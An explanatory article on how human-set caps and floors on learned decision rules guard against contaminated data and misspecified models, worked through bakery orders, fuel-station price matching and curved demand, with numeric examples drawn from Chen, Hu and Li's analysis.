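# Human-set limits on algorithmic decisions as protection against bad data and wrong models

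## What clipping a recommendation does

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use software to calculate numbers they act on, such as a price, a sales forecast or a dose, from past data. A *learned decision rule* is any procedure fitted to past data that outputs such a number, called its *recommendation*. The people in charge often set limits in advance on the recommendations they will accept. For example, a manager may set a maximum price and charge that maximum whenever the software recommends more. Such a limit, whether a cap, a floor or both, is a *human-set bound*.

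A manager's bound may not improve a rule's recommendations, because the bound is crude and the rule has processed far more data than the manager could hold in mind. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022), which followed a consulting project on fuel prices, first shows that if the recommendations approach the best decision as data accumulate, a bound that does not improve with data usually adds nothing in the long run. A bound is more likely to help when the rule has a fault that more data will not fix.

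### Three faults in a bakery's daily order

*Data-driven inventory management for new products* (2025) uses a French bakery's sales of a 200-gram loaf from January 2021 to September 2022 to help set each day's order of a new 400-gram loaf for the next day. Bread still unsold after three days is thrown away.

In a simpler shop, with invented numbers, a rule sets tomorrow's bread order using the day of the week and the weather forecast. These facts about the particular case are the rule's *covariates*. Ordering too much wastes bread, and ordering too little means turning customers away. The *loss* measures how much worse an order is than the best one, which is called the *optimal decision*. Tomorrow's optimal decision is 110 loaves, but the baker doesn't know this number and the rule doesn't have it as an input.

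The rule can go wrong because some of the records it is based on are wrong. If an assistant typed 800 instead of 80 on a few Saturdays, the rule will order too much bread for later Saturdays. This is *data contamination*, a term that also covers tampering, for instance by a supplier who profits from large orders.

Even when the records are perfect, a model may be unable to fit them because it assumes the wrong relationship, a problem called *model misspecification*. Suppose the rule assumes that every extra degree of warmth sells the same number of extra loaves, but customers buy more bread as winter eases and less in a heatwave. Ten more years of sales data would make the estimated slope very precise, but a straight line still couldn't fit both the rise and the fall.

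Even if the records and the model are both sound, tomorrow's input may be wrong, which is called a *live data error*. For example, if the weather service sends a zero in place of a missing temperature, the rule orders for freezing weather in July. Cleaning the old sales records doesn't prevent this kind of error.

Chen and colleagues classify the faults slightly differently. They treat a missing fact, such as a competitor's price, as a separate fault, although it is closely related to misspecification because the model has no place for the fact. They classify live data errors, which are wrong covariates at the moment of prediction, as contamination.

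### Clipping, and what it is not

The baker cannot inspect the model, but is confident that the right order is never below 60 loaves or above 140. *Clipping* replaces a recommendation outside this range by the nearest end of the range. With x for the recommendation, L for the lower limit and U for the upper one, the decision is

clip(x) = min(max(x, L), U).

The inner step raises anything below 60 to 60, and the outer step lowers anything above 140 to 140. A recommendation of 400 becomes 140, one of 20 becomes 60, and one of 95 stays at 95. The bound *binds* when clipping changes the decision, as it does for 400 and 20. Chen gives a pricing example in Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*. A manager believes that today's price should be 3 to 7 per cent above yesterday's, so when the software recommends a rise of 10 per cent, the price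 goes up by 7 per cent.

Statisticians also use the same formula without human-set limits. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) applies it, with a range computed from the data, to make a learning algorithm's output depend less on any single training record. Removing a record can therefore shift the range too, and the proof has to account for that. The baker's range doesn't have this problem because it is fixed beforehand, so a mistyped Saturday figure can't change it.

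A warning is a much weaker safeguard than a fixed limit. Hospital infusion pumps have "soft" limits, which a nurse can dismiss, and "hard" limits, which the nurse cannot. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020, analysed by employees of the medical company Baxter. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts on average. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts counted as leading to reprogramming, partly because the study counts every hard-limit alert this way. Many of the overridden alerts probably concerned doses that clinicians had good reason to give, but the data cannot separate these from mistakes.

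A hard limit on a pump refuses the dose instead of clipping it, so a person must enter another dose or leave the safety software. The difference can matter a good deal, as a trading accident in London suggests. On 2 May 2022, according to the FCA, Britain's conduct regulator for financial firms, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and the others could be "clicked through". A person made this error, not a learned rule, but the choice of safeguard is the same. A block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it, whereas a clip at, say,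 $100 million would have prevented most of the damage but still sold $42 million too much, because a clipped order still goes through. Clipping suits decisions that somebody has to make anyway, such as how much bread a shop should have tomorrow.

In a full override, a person may replace the recommendation with anything, which can catch errors that no fixed range would catch. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into the live calculation. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the hotline's workers sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Any sensible range would have allowed a score of 13, but the workers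 also had information from the phone call and the county's records.

They did less well when the score was too high. The software marked its highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of the marked cases that the correct score would not have marked, though some of these may have deserved investigation for reasons outside the score. An override depends on the person paying attention at the time, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors are less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. The baker sets a range once, in calm conditions, and it still applies on days when nobody is checking.

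Another alternative is to average the rule's recommendation with the baker's own guess. Combining partly independent forecasts often reduces the mean squared error. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, uses this long-standing result to explain why a simple average of two models helped. But averaging alters good recommendations as well as bad ones, and it doesn't limit the damage a bad one can do. If the baker guesses 100, the average is 250 when the rule outputs 400 and 2,050 when it outputs 4,000, while clipping gives 140 both times. However, clipping doesn't use the baker's guess inside the range, where averaging might have improved an ordinary day's order.

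### The guarantee for a single number

Let x* be the optimal decision. Suppose that it lies within the range, so that L ≤ x* ≤ U, and that the loss never falls as the decision moves away from x* (mathematicians call such a loss quasiconvex). The loss can rise faster on one side than on the other. For example, running out of bread may cost far more than throwing some away. There are then three cases.

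- If x lies inside the range, clipping leaves it alone and the loss stays the same.
- If x is above U, clipping moves it down to U. Since x* ≤ U < x, the move goes towards x* and does not overshoot it, so the loss at U is no higher than the loss at x.
- If x is below L, the same argument works in mirror image.

So clipping never increases the loss. The proof assumes nothing about where x came from, so the result holds even with contaminated records, a badly chosen model, a broken sensor, or an adversary who picks x. It holds for each decision, and therefore on average. Chen and colleagues prove the averaged version for a range that is certain to contain the optimum. The same fact is a routine step in learning theory. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) uses it for absolute error, where clipping a prediction to a range that contains the true value never moves it further from that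 value.

The clipped decision and x* both lie between L and U, so they differ by at most U − L. For the baker, this limits the error to 80 loaves, however absurd the recommendation. The error reaches 80 only when the optimum is at one end of the range and the recommendation is at or beyond the other; with an optimum of 110, the error is at most 50. This guarantee limits the error in loaves but doesn't establish what that error costs. Clipping also doesn't correct contamination that shifts the order from 110 to 135, because 135 is within the limits.

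Both assumptions are needed. Suppose a shop earns most at a price of €10, nearly as much at €20, where it reaches different customers, and very little at €15. A range from €5 to €15 contains the best price, but clipping turns a good recommendation of €20 into a bad one of €15. The loss has two valleys, so moving from €20 towards the best price increases the loss before reducing it.

If the range leaves out x*, clipping worsens at least one recommendation, x* itself. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) reports Steinwart and Christmann's result that clipping never raises a convex loss if and only if the loss reaches its minimum somewhere in the range. Squared error meets this condition for a suitable range, but the logistic loss, which is common in classification, doesn't meet it for any range because it keeps falling as the output grows and never reaches a minimum.

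*Coverage* is how often the range contains the optimal decision. Covariates such as weather and day of the week make high coverage harder to achieve because the optimal decision changes with them. If the best order is 70 loaves on a wet Monday and 130 on a fine Saturday, a single fixed range must include both. A baker who replaces a single range of 60 to 140 with 60 to 90 for slow days and 110 to 140 for busy ones cuts the worst-case error from 80 loaves to 30. But the baker has to know which kind of day it is, and an error in the live data may corrupt that information.

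### Numbers that depend on each other

The guarantee covers one number at a time. Many decisions come in pairs or larger sets: flour and yeast, price and stock. Let x and y measure how far the flour and the yeast are from their best amounts, in suitable units, and let the loss be

(x − y)² + 0.01(x² + y²).

The large term in the loss penalizes a mismatch between the two ingredients, and the small term penalizes a batch of the wrong size. The optimum is (0, 0). A recommendation of (5, 5) makes too big a batch in the right proportions, and its loss is only 0.5. If the baker limits the flour to the range from −1 to 1, which contains the optimal value of 0, clipping changes the recommendation to (1, 5). The loss rises to 16 + 0.26 = 16.26, more than thirty times the loss without clipping.

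The three-case proof is still valid, but it no longer applies here. With y stuck at 5, the best value of x is about 4.95, which is outside the range. The baker's limits include the best amount of flour for the ideal amount of yeast, but the baker is using a different amount of yeast.

Giving both numbers the same limits fixes this example, since clipping both to [−1, 1] yields (1, 1), with a loss of 0.02. But this doesn't always work. If the two numbers have to offset each other, so that the large term becomes (x + y)², then (5, −5) has a loss of 0.5, and limits of −1 to 10 on both turn it into (5, −1), where the loss is again 16.26. Clipping each number separately is safe when the total loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each number, each meeting the conditions above. Otherwise somebody has to readjust the other numbers after the clip. In the flour example, moving y to about 0.99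 once x is fixed at 1 reduces the loss to about 0.02, but this requires knowing how the ingredients interact, which setting a simple limit does not.

Designers of optimization software encountered a similar problem with clipping long ago. Newton-type methods account for how variables interact when choosing a step, and the obvious way to enforce upper and lower limits is to clip each variable after the step. *A generalization of variable elimination for separable inverse problems beyond least squares* (2013) recounts that Bertsekas showed this can stop the method from converging, and that he fixed the problem by treating the variables at their limits separately.

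### Too wide or too tight

A bound on a single number can fail in two ways. Suppose the optimal order is 110 loaves. A range from 0 to 1,000 contains the optimum but is too wide to stop an order of 400, which is 290 loaves too many. A range from 60 to 90 is so tight that it excludes the optimum. It reduces a perfect recommendation of 110 to 90, so the baker causes a shortage of 20 loaves that the software would have avoided.

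However, the tight range also cuts the order of 400 to 90, which reduces the error from 290 loaves to 20. Even when a range misses the optimum, the error can't exceed the range's width plus its distance from the optimum, which here is 30 + 20, or 50 loaves. Whether clipping improves bad orders more than it worsens good ones depends on how large the rule's own errors are. Chen and colleagues work out this balance for a price cap.

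They also show that, for a fixed cap, the benefit is greatest when the cap equals the optimal decision, with no safety margin. Nobody can follow this as advice, because a person who knew the optimal decision wouldn't need the rule. The baker has to use judgement to balance the range's width against its coverage. How well people judge their own ranges can be checked, as researchers have done with finance chiefs' forecasts.

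## A fuel station's price cap when the algorithm ignores competitors

A fuel station's manager has to choose a price cap without knowing the best price. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in their consulting project, where stations use software such as PDI Fuel Pricing to recommend what to charge. Chen told Rotman Insights Hub that managers usually have the authority to override the software but aren't sure they know better. The software has a continuous record of the station's own prices and sales, but it often lacks the rival's price because somebody has to go and check it. The manager can see that price across the road and use it as a cap, charging what the software recommends but never more than the rival charges.

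### What a cap is worth on average

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at price x. The recommendation x varies with the data that the software happened to receive, and the cap U can vary too, since the manager may change it from day to day. When the cap binds, the station suffers the loss ℓ(U) instead of ℓ(x). Averaging over all days gives

benefit of the cap = E[(ℓ(x) − ℓ(U)) · 1{x > U}].

Here E means the average, and 1{x > U} equals 1 when the cap binds and 0 when it doesn't. Even a badly chosen cap therefore has no effect on days when the software recommends a price below it. The cap helps only if it is a better price than the recommendation on the days it binds.

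The formula is exact but hard to use, because it compares two losses on the same day, but a station charges only one price at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore derive one condition that guarantees the cap is beneficial and another that any beneficial cap must meet. Both conditions come from sorting the days by whether the cap is too low.

If the cap U is above the best price x*, it can't do harm, because the allowed range contains x*. If U is at or below x*, its effect depends on the software's recommendation. When the recommendation is above x*, the cap replaces one error with another. When the recommendation is between U and x*, the cap lowers a reasonable price further and adds at most ℓ(U) to the loss. When the recommendation is below U, the cap has no effect.

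A pessimistic accountant would charge the cap ℓ(U) on every day it is too low, even if it doesn't bind. The accountant would credit it with ℓ(x) only on those too-low days when the software overshoots, and would ignore everything gained on the other days. If the cap still comes out ahead, it must help. This is the sufficient condition:

E[ℓ(x) · 1{x > x*, U ≤ x*}] ≥ E[ℓ(U) · 1{U ≤ x*}].

An optimistic accountant would credit the cap with removing the whole loss from every overshooting recommendation, and charge it only when the software overshoots and the cap is too low. If the cap comes out behind even so, it must do harm. A cap that helps therefore has to meet the necessary condition:

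E[ℓ(x) · 1{x ≥ x*}] ≥ E[ℓ(U) · 1{U ≤ x* < x}].

If the cap and the recommendation vary independently, the sufficient condition becomes simpler. It is enough for the software's average loss from overshooting, counting all other days as zero, to be at least the cap's average loss *on the days when the cap is too low*. A firm can then compare records from days when it followed the software with records from days when it followed the manager, without needing both losses for the same day. It still has to know whether each decision was too high or too low. A forecaster eventually finds this out, at least roughly, but a station that charged $3.50 may never learn whether $3.40 would have earned more.

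The words "on the days when the cap is too low" matter because a bad cap can do harm even if it is rare. Chen and colleagues construct an example of this. In a simplified version, the software's squared error averages 1, and it overshoots half the time. The manager sets no cap on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day sets one that is at least 1 unit too low, with a squared shortfall averaging 3. The cap binds whenever the software overshoots, so the average loss on capped days is at least half of 3, or 1.5, compared with 1 without the cap. If the manager did this only once in 10,000 days, the total harm would be smaller, but there would still be no days on which a cap helped to offset it.

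Managers often want a floor as well. In Chen and colleagues' example, the manager requires a markup between $0.10 and $0.30 a litre, whatever the software recommends. The benefit is then the sum of two terms like the one above, one for days when the cap binds and one for days when the floor binds. The sufficient condition also adds up the two sides, so a range can satisfy it even if the floor alone would not, provided the cap's gains offset the losses from the floor's mistakes.

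With covariates such as the price of crude oil, the formulas stay the same, except that ℓ and x* depend on the covariates and the average is also taken over them. A limit on the markup moves with the station's costs, unlike a fixed limit on the pump price, so a manager has good reason to think in terms of markups.

### Why a sound algorithm outgrows its cap

The best fixed cap equals x*. Lowering a cap from above x* moves every price it binds on closer to x*, so the average loss falls or stays the same. Lowering the cap below x* moves those prices away again, which raises the average loss.

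How much a mistake in the cap matters depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose a station averages x* customers per hour, and the hourly count has a standard deviation of σ = 10. The software estimates x* by averaging the counts from n past hours, so its mean squared error is σ²/n, half of which comes from overestimates. Chen and colleagues' sufficient condition then requires that the mean squared shortfall of the caps that are too low be at most σ²/(2n).

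This allows a root-mean-square shortfall of 0.71 customers with 100 hours of data, but only 0.07 with 10,000 hours. The manager therefore has to be ten times as accurate to be sure of helping, despite knowing no more than before.

For a fixed cap that is too low, the necessary condition sets the threshold at a shortfall of 1 customer for 100 hours and 0.1 for 10,000. With normally distributed errors, the true break-even point lies between the thresholds from the two conditions, at shortfalls of about 0.84 and 0.084, so the conditions are close enough to be useful here. The mean squared errors for four choices of cap are as follows.

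| Cap on the estimate | 100 hours of data | 10,000 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 above the true average | 0.59 | 0.010 |
| Exactly at the true average | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 below the true average | 0.66 | 0.25 |

With little data, all three caps help, including the one that is too low. With plenty of data, the cap that is slightly too high almost never binds, so it has almost no effect, while the cap that is slightly too low makes the error 25 times as large. A manager who is unsure is therefore safer setting the cap too high, because the worst outcome is a useless cap.

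The same thing happens in linear regression, where the software estimates how the best decision depends on covariates. Its mean squared error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To keep up, a human-set range would need errors that shrink just as fast, or it would need to contain the best decision almost always. Chen and colleagues consider both requirements impractical. A very wide range would meet the second, but it would rarely constrain the software's decision.

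This negative result assumes that the recommendation approaches x* as data accumulate. A fuel station's software may instead approach the wrong price.

### Software that leaves out the rival

Suppose there are two stations. The manager's station charges p, the rival charges p′, and the manager's station sells

α − βp + γp′,

where β is greater than γ and both are positive. Sales fall when the station raises its own price and rise, by less, when the rival raises its price. Revenue is p times this quantity. It forms a single hill, with its top at

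(α + γp′) / (2β),

which is the station's *best response* to the rival's price.

Two other prices are useful for comparison. When both stations charge the *Nash equilibrium* price, α/(2β − γ), neither can gain by changing its price alone. If they instead agreed to maximize their combined revenue, they would charge the higher *collusive price*, α/(2(β − γ)).

The software fits a straight line to the station's own prices and sales, ignoring competitors, and recommends the price that would maximize revenue on that line. Such models are common. One argument for them is that the fitted line might already reflect competition, because the sales data come from a market with competitors. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) found in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* that this is true in some circumstances but not in others.

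In Chen and colleagues' version, the result depends on how the two stations' past prices moved together. They assume that both stations' prices had the same average μ and the same variance, with a correlation of ρ between 0 and 1. When the station charged p, the best straight-line guess for the rival's price was then μ + ρ(p − μ). Putting this in place of p′ gives the line that the software finds with unlimited data:

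[α + γμ(1 − ρ)] − (β − γρ)p.

The true effect of the station's own price is β, but the software estimates β − γρ. If the rival tended to raise its price at the same time, the station kept customers that it would have lost by raising its price alone. The software attributes this to customers who don't much mind high prices. Statisticians call the error *omitted-variable bias*. The recommended price approaches

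p_a = [α + γμ(1 − ρ)] / [2(β − γρ)].

More data brings the software closer to this number, whether or not it is a good price.

In this example, α = 10, β = 2 and γ = 1, with prices in dollars per gallon and sales in thousands of gallons a day. The equilibrium price is 10/3, or about $3.33, and the collusive price is $5. If past prices were perfectly correlated, the software recommends $5. If they were uncorrelated and averaged $3.33, it recommends $3.33. The online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2020) gives the same two outcomes for this kind of model, with uncorrelated prices leading to the equilibrium price in the long run.

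The obvious repair is to add the rival's price to the model. Chen says that employees could collect competitors' prices and enter them by hand, but that someone would also have to program the software to weight them correctly. The station's records may contain the rival's price much less often than its own. If the two prices always moved together, even a complete record would show only the combined effect β − γ, and many different pairs of β and γ would fit it equally well. Telling the two effects apart would require some days on which the prices moved separately.

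### Matching the rival's price

The manager can instead cap the recommendation at the rival's price, so that the station charges the lower of p_a and p′. The cap requires no sales data or estimates of α, β or γ, and it is easy to explain to staff.

In the first case, the software learned from perfectly correlated prices and recommends $5 while the rival charges $3. At $5, the station sells 3,000 gallons and takes in $15,000. If it matches the rival, it sells 7,000 gallons and takes in $21,000. The best possible price, $3.25, would bring in $21,125, so matching recovers nearly all of the lost revenue.

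The software that learned from uncorrelated prices averaging $3.33 recommends $3.33 when the rival charges $2. At that price, the station takes in about $17,800 a day, close to the $18,000 it would take in at the best price, $3. If the cap makes the station match the rival, it sells 8,000 gallons and takes in only $16,000, so the cap costs it about $1,800 a day.

In both cases the cap is below the best price, so the guarantee for a range containing the best decision doesn't apply. Under this model, the revenue lost is β times the squared distance from the best price, so the cap helps only if it is closer to the best price than the software's recommendation is. With a rival at $3, the best price is $3.25. The $3 cap is $0.25 too low and the recommendation is $1.75 too high, so the cap reduces the loss. With a rival at $2, the best price is $3. The $2 cap is $1 too low and the recommendation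 is $0.33 too high, so the cap increases the loss.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this comparison into a threshold for the rival's price. It assumes that past prices averaged at least the equilibrium price, which they consider mild, since prices in such a market should lie between the equilibrium and the collusive level. Matching then never reduces revenue if the rival charges at least

p_L = [αβ − 2αγρ − βγ(1 − ρ)μ] / [2(β − γρ)(β − γ)],

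and it strictly increases revenue if the rival's price lies between p_L and p_a.

The expression is easier to understand once p_a is substituted into it. Because the revenue hill is symmetric, the cap beats the recommendation when the midpoint between them is above the best response. Solving for p′ gives

p_L = (α − βp_a) / (β − γ).

The higher the software's price, the lower the rival's price can be and still be worth matching. The thresholds below use the numbers above, with past prices averaging $3.33.

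| Correlation of past prices | Software's price | Lowest rival price worth matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 0.5 | $3.89 | $2.22 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $0 |

With perfect correlation, matching improves on the software at any positive rival price below $5. With no correlation, the cap binds only when the rival charges less than $3.33, and it always does harm when it binds. Chen and colleagues describe price matching as beneficial unless the rival's price is significantly below the equilibrium, but in the uncorrelated case matching does harm even when the rival's price is only one cent below it.

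The theorem adds to the containment guarantee only when the rival charges less than the equilibrium price of $3.33. If the rival charges more than that, the best response is lower than the rival's price. At a rival price of $4, for instance, the best response is $3.50, so a $4 cap allows it and can't do harm. If the rival charges less than $3.33, the best response is higher than the rival's price, so matching the rival always means charging too little. The cap then helps only if the software's overcharging was worse than this undercharging.

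A manager can't calculate p_L without knowing α, β and γ, but can look for the cause of the software's bias. If the station's past price changes usually coincided with the rival's, the software probably recommends too high a price, and matching the rival's price is a good correction. If the station varied its prices independently, for example in a deliberate trial, the software's estimate of how customers respond should be sound. The software still won't account for a sale the rival is having today, but a modest price cut would be a better response than matching a deep discount.

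The theorem covers revenue rather than profit, so it ignores what the station pays for fuel. Matching a rival that sells below the station's own cost would lose money on every gallon. The theorem also covers only one rival. Chen advises using the market average as the cap, which would make a single station's discount less influential, but the theorem doesn't establish how well that works. The paper analyses a model and gives no sales results from real stations.

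### Where the correlation comes from

The value of matching depends heavily on ρ, so why past prices are correlated matters. Crude oil is a large cost for every station, so their prices tend to rise and fall together. Software that includes the oil price as a covariate can account for movement caused by oil costs, but not for movement caused by stations watching and copying each other.

If the software keeps recommending more than the rival charges and the manager keeps matching the rival, the station copies the rival's price every day. Software fitted to those days alone would find a perfect correlation between the two prices and recommend $5, even if it had started with good data. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by one of its experts, reports that overrides also alter what pricing software learns in other settings. At the station, the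 cap would correct each day's price but make the next recommendation worse, so the manager could never safely stop using it.

Prices can also become correlated when no firm copies another. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study firms that start with independent random prices. Each firm then repeatedly fits a line to its own prices and sales, ignoring its competitors' prices, and charges the best price according to that line. If two firms both start well below the equilibrium price, both find that they should charge more, so their prices rise together. The resulting positive correlation makes customers look less sensitive to price in each firm's records than they really are, which pushes both prices up further.

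Baek and colleagues prove that when the firms start with the same average price, prices stay there if that average is between the equilibrium and collusive prices, and otherwise move to the collusive price, or to the highest price allowed if that is lower. The proof applies in the limit of very little initial variation and a very long run. With the numbers used here, two stations that both started around $4 would stay at $4, while two that started around $3 would end up at $5. Baek and colleagues also ran simulations calibrated to rental housing in Greater Boston, with different kinds of apartments and a curved demand function. Prices above the equilibrium still appeared quickly across a broad range of starting conditions.

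This outcome isn't inevitable. Larger initial variation pulls prices back towards the equilibrium, because it gives each firm more evidence about what happens when only its own price changes. Baek and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers in which firms keep making independent price changes instead of stopping after an initial trial, and those changes are enough to lead to the equilibrium price. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, earlier work by Cooper and colleagues showed that prices reach the equilibrium when each seller already knows the true slope and estimates only the intercept, but reach the collusive price when each seller knows the intercept and estimates the slope. When sellers estimate both, the final price depends on where they start and can be above or below the equilibrium.

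If both stations' software has drifted to $5, capping one station's price at the other's doesn't lower it. The manager's best price against a rival at $5 is $3.75, which would raise daily revenue from $25,000 to about $28,100, but a rule that only matches the rival's price would never set it that low. The gain might not last, because the rival could cut its price too. If both stations kept responding to each other's cuts, they would end up at the equilibrium price of $3.33, with daily revenue of about $22,200 each. Cooper and colleagues likewise found that sellers can earn more with models that ignore competition than they would at the equilibrium. Price matching leaves both stations at $5, so their customers pay $1.67 a gallon more than they would at the equilibrium.

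## A straight-line demand model fitted to curved demand

Pricing software can recommend a bad price even when a shop has no competitors. In the second case that Chen and colleagues analyse, such a shop uses software that assumes sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but demand often follows a curve. Raising a price from $1 to $2 may drive away most customers, while raising it from $9 to $10 loses only a few because few remain. Chen told Rotman Insights Hub that pricing software typically uses a fairly simple equation for the effect of price, so some error is inevitable. A firm may even accept the error knowingly, as the seller does in *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022) by using a straight line to reduce computation.

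### One experiment, read in two ways

The shop pays c for each unit and normally charges p̄. Customers would resent arbitrary price changes, so it experiments with discounts, using a grid of n + 1 evenly spaced prices between p̄ and c. The shop records its sales K times at each price, for instance over K weeks.

The software fits a straight line, α̂ − β̂p, to all the records by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. It then recommends the price that would maximize profit if the line were true:

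p_a = α̂/(2β̂) + c/2.

The person averages the sales at each price, works out the average profit, and finds the price that earned the most, all without fitting a model. They then clip the software's recommendation to the range from the next lower price on the grid to the next higher one.

The software uses all the records at once and can recommend a price that the shop has never tried. The person uses only the K records at each price, but makes no assumption about the shape of demand.

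### Why more sales data doesn't help the software

Proposition 4 in the paper describes how fast each method settles down. For the software, let p_a* be the price it would recommend if it knew average sales at every grid price exactly. The chance that its actual recommendation is at least δ away from p_a* is at most

4 exp(−bnK),

where b doesn't depend on n or K. This shrinks very quickly as records accumulate. But p_a* is the best price for the fitted line, not for the real customers, so more data only makes the software more consistent in recommending the wrong price.

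For the person, the chance that the range misses the truly best price is at most

2(n + 1) exp(−Kλ²(p̄ − c)⁴ / (32σ²p̄²n⁴)).

Here σ measures the noise in each sales record, and λ measures how sharply the profit curve bends. The proof relies on each step along the grid away from the best price lowering profit by at least λ/2 times the squared step. If the averages are accurate enough to show these drops, observed profit rises up to the best price and falls after it. The highest observed profit is then at one of the two grid prices around the best price, and the range contains the best price in both cases.

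Because of the n⁴, a fine grid needs many more records. Halving the step cuts the smallest profit difference to a quarter, and detecting that smaller difference takes 16 times as many records at each price. Suppose c is $1, p̄ is $10, and λ and σ are both 1. With 11 prices (n = 10), the formula gives about 30,000 records per price to certify that the range contains the best price 95% of the time. If each record covers an hour, the experiment would take about 38 years. With four prices (n = 3), it would take about 200 records per price, or a little over a month. These are worst-case figures, and a real shop would probably need far fewer records, but the advice to try a few prices for a long time is sound.

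Theorem 2 then applies the usual guarantee that clipping never lowers profit if the profit curve has a single peak and the range contains the best price. With a fixed grid and unlimited records, the range is certain to contain the best price, because the person knows the true profit at every grid price. More data therefore improves the range, even though it can't make a straight line fit curved demand.

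### A case where clipping helps

Suppose a shop sells 1,000/p² units a week at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs it $1. This demand curve is *isoelastic*, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by about the same percentage, here roughly 2%. Profit is highest at $2, where the shop sells 250 units and makes $250. The shop doesn't know this, so it tries 11 prices from $1 to $10, in 90-cent steps, for long enough to average out the noise. The results at five of these prices show what goes wrong.

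| Price | Units sold per week | Units according to the line | Actual weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1,000 | 443 | $0 |
| $1.90 | 277 | 385 | $249 |
| $2.80 | 128 | 326 | $230 |
| $4.60 | 47 | 208 | $170 |
| $10.00 | 10 | −146 | $90 |

The line is far too low at both ends and far too high in the middle. It recommends $4.39, where it predicts sales of 222 units and a profit of $751. The shop would sell only 52 units and make $176, or 70% of the maximum. The person sees that $1.90 earned the most and allows prices between $1 and $2.80. Clipping lowers the price to $2.80 and raises profit to $230, or 92% of the maximum.

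Trying more prices between $1 and $10 wouldn't help the software. Even with an unlimited number of them, it would recommend $4.40. The trouble is that least squares gives every tried price the same weight, including the many high prices at which the shop sells almost nothing. In fact, if nobody at all had bought above $1, the line would still have recommended $4.15. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that a falling line fitted to such a grid never recommends less than

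c + (p̄ − c)(1/3 + 1/(6n)),

which is slightly more than a third of the way from the cost to the normal price. If the best price is well below that level, the software can't find it.

This also explains when clipping must change the decision. The upper end of the range is at most two grid steps above the best price, and if p̄ is high enough, the lowest price that the line could recommend is above that. For the demand curve here and n = 10, Chen and colleagues' condition is a normal price of more than 9.75 times the cost, which the shop's $10 only just meets. (The paper prints 2.25 times, but its own formula gives 9.75.)

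Testing a wider spread of prices makes both the software's recommendation and the range worse. If the shop spread its 11 prices between $1 and $20, the software would recommend $7.83, which would earn 45% of the maximum. The range would be $1 to $4.80, and clipping the recommendation to $4.80 would earn 66%.

### A case where it does nothing

Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with a gentler curve, on which sales are 10·exp(−p/3) and the cost is again $1. Profit is highest at $4. The shop tries the ten whole-dollar prices from $1 to $10 and records sales three times at each. Because of noise in the records, the person picks $5 as the best price and allows $4 to $6. This range includes the true best price, at its edge. But the line fitted to the same records gives a recommended price of about $5.05, which the limits allow, so the shop still loses about 5% of the maximum profit.

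Better data would hardly change this. With perfect records, the person would pick $4 and allow $3 to $5, while the straight-line model would set $5.01. Clipping the price to that range would lower it by a cent and recover about a tenth of a percentage point of profit. Under the paper's condition for exponential demand, the bound is guaranteed to make a difference on a grid of ten prices only if the normal price is above $29.50.

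Both examples rely on Theorem 2, which only requires each profit curve to have a single peak, as both do. The error formula in Proposition 4 does not apply because it requires the curve to bend downwards over the whole grid. The curve stops bending downwards at $3 with isoelastic demand and at $7 with exponential demand. Beyond those points profit flattens out, so neighbouring prices become harder to tell apart than the formula assumes.

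A straight line can cost a shop 30% of its profit, as in the first example, but the loss is often smaller. Cohen, Perakis and Pindyck (2020), in *A Simple Rule for Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand*, studied a seller with no sales data who assumes a straight line and charges the midpoint between the unit cost and the highest price that anyone would pay. For quadratic demand curves, the best possible profit was at most 9% higher than this seller's. For 100,000 randomly generated curves with a cost of zero, it was about 13% higher on average. The rule did badly when customers were very sensitive to price and the cost was low compared with the highest price. In the isoelastic example, which meets these conditions, the rule would charge $5.50 and earn only 60% of the maximum profit.

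Cohen and colleagues also prove that their rule sets the price too high if demand flattens out as the price rises, and too low if demand gets steeper. Knowing only which way demand curves is therefore enough to tell whether a price cap or a price floor is more likely to be useful.

### Why not charge the best price already tried?

In the isoelastic example, clipping raises profit from 70% to 92% of the maximum. But the person already knows that $1.90 earned more than $2.80, and charging $1.90 would earn 99.7% of the maximum.

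This happens because both ends of the range are prices that the shop has tried and the person passed over, since another price had earned at least as much. Whenever the bound overrides the software's recommendation, the shop therefore charges a price that has earned no more than another it has already tried. Theorem 2 doesn't show this because it compares the clipped price only with the software's recommendation. If the shop has plenty of records, it would do better to follow the software when the recommendation is inside the range and otherwise charge the tried price that earned the most. If it has few records, the choice is less clear because the best observed profit may be due to luck.

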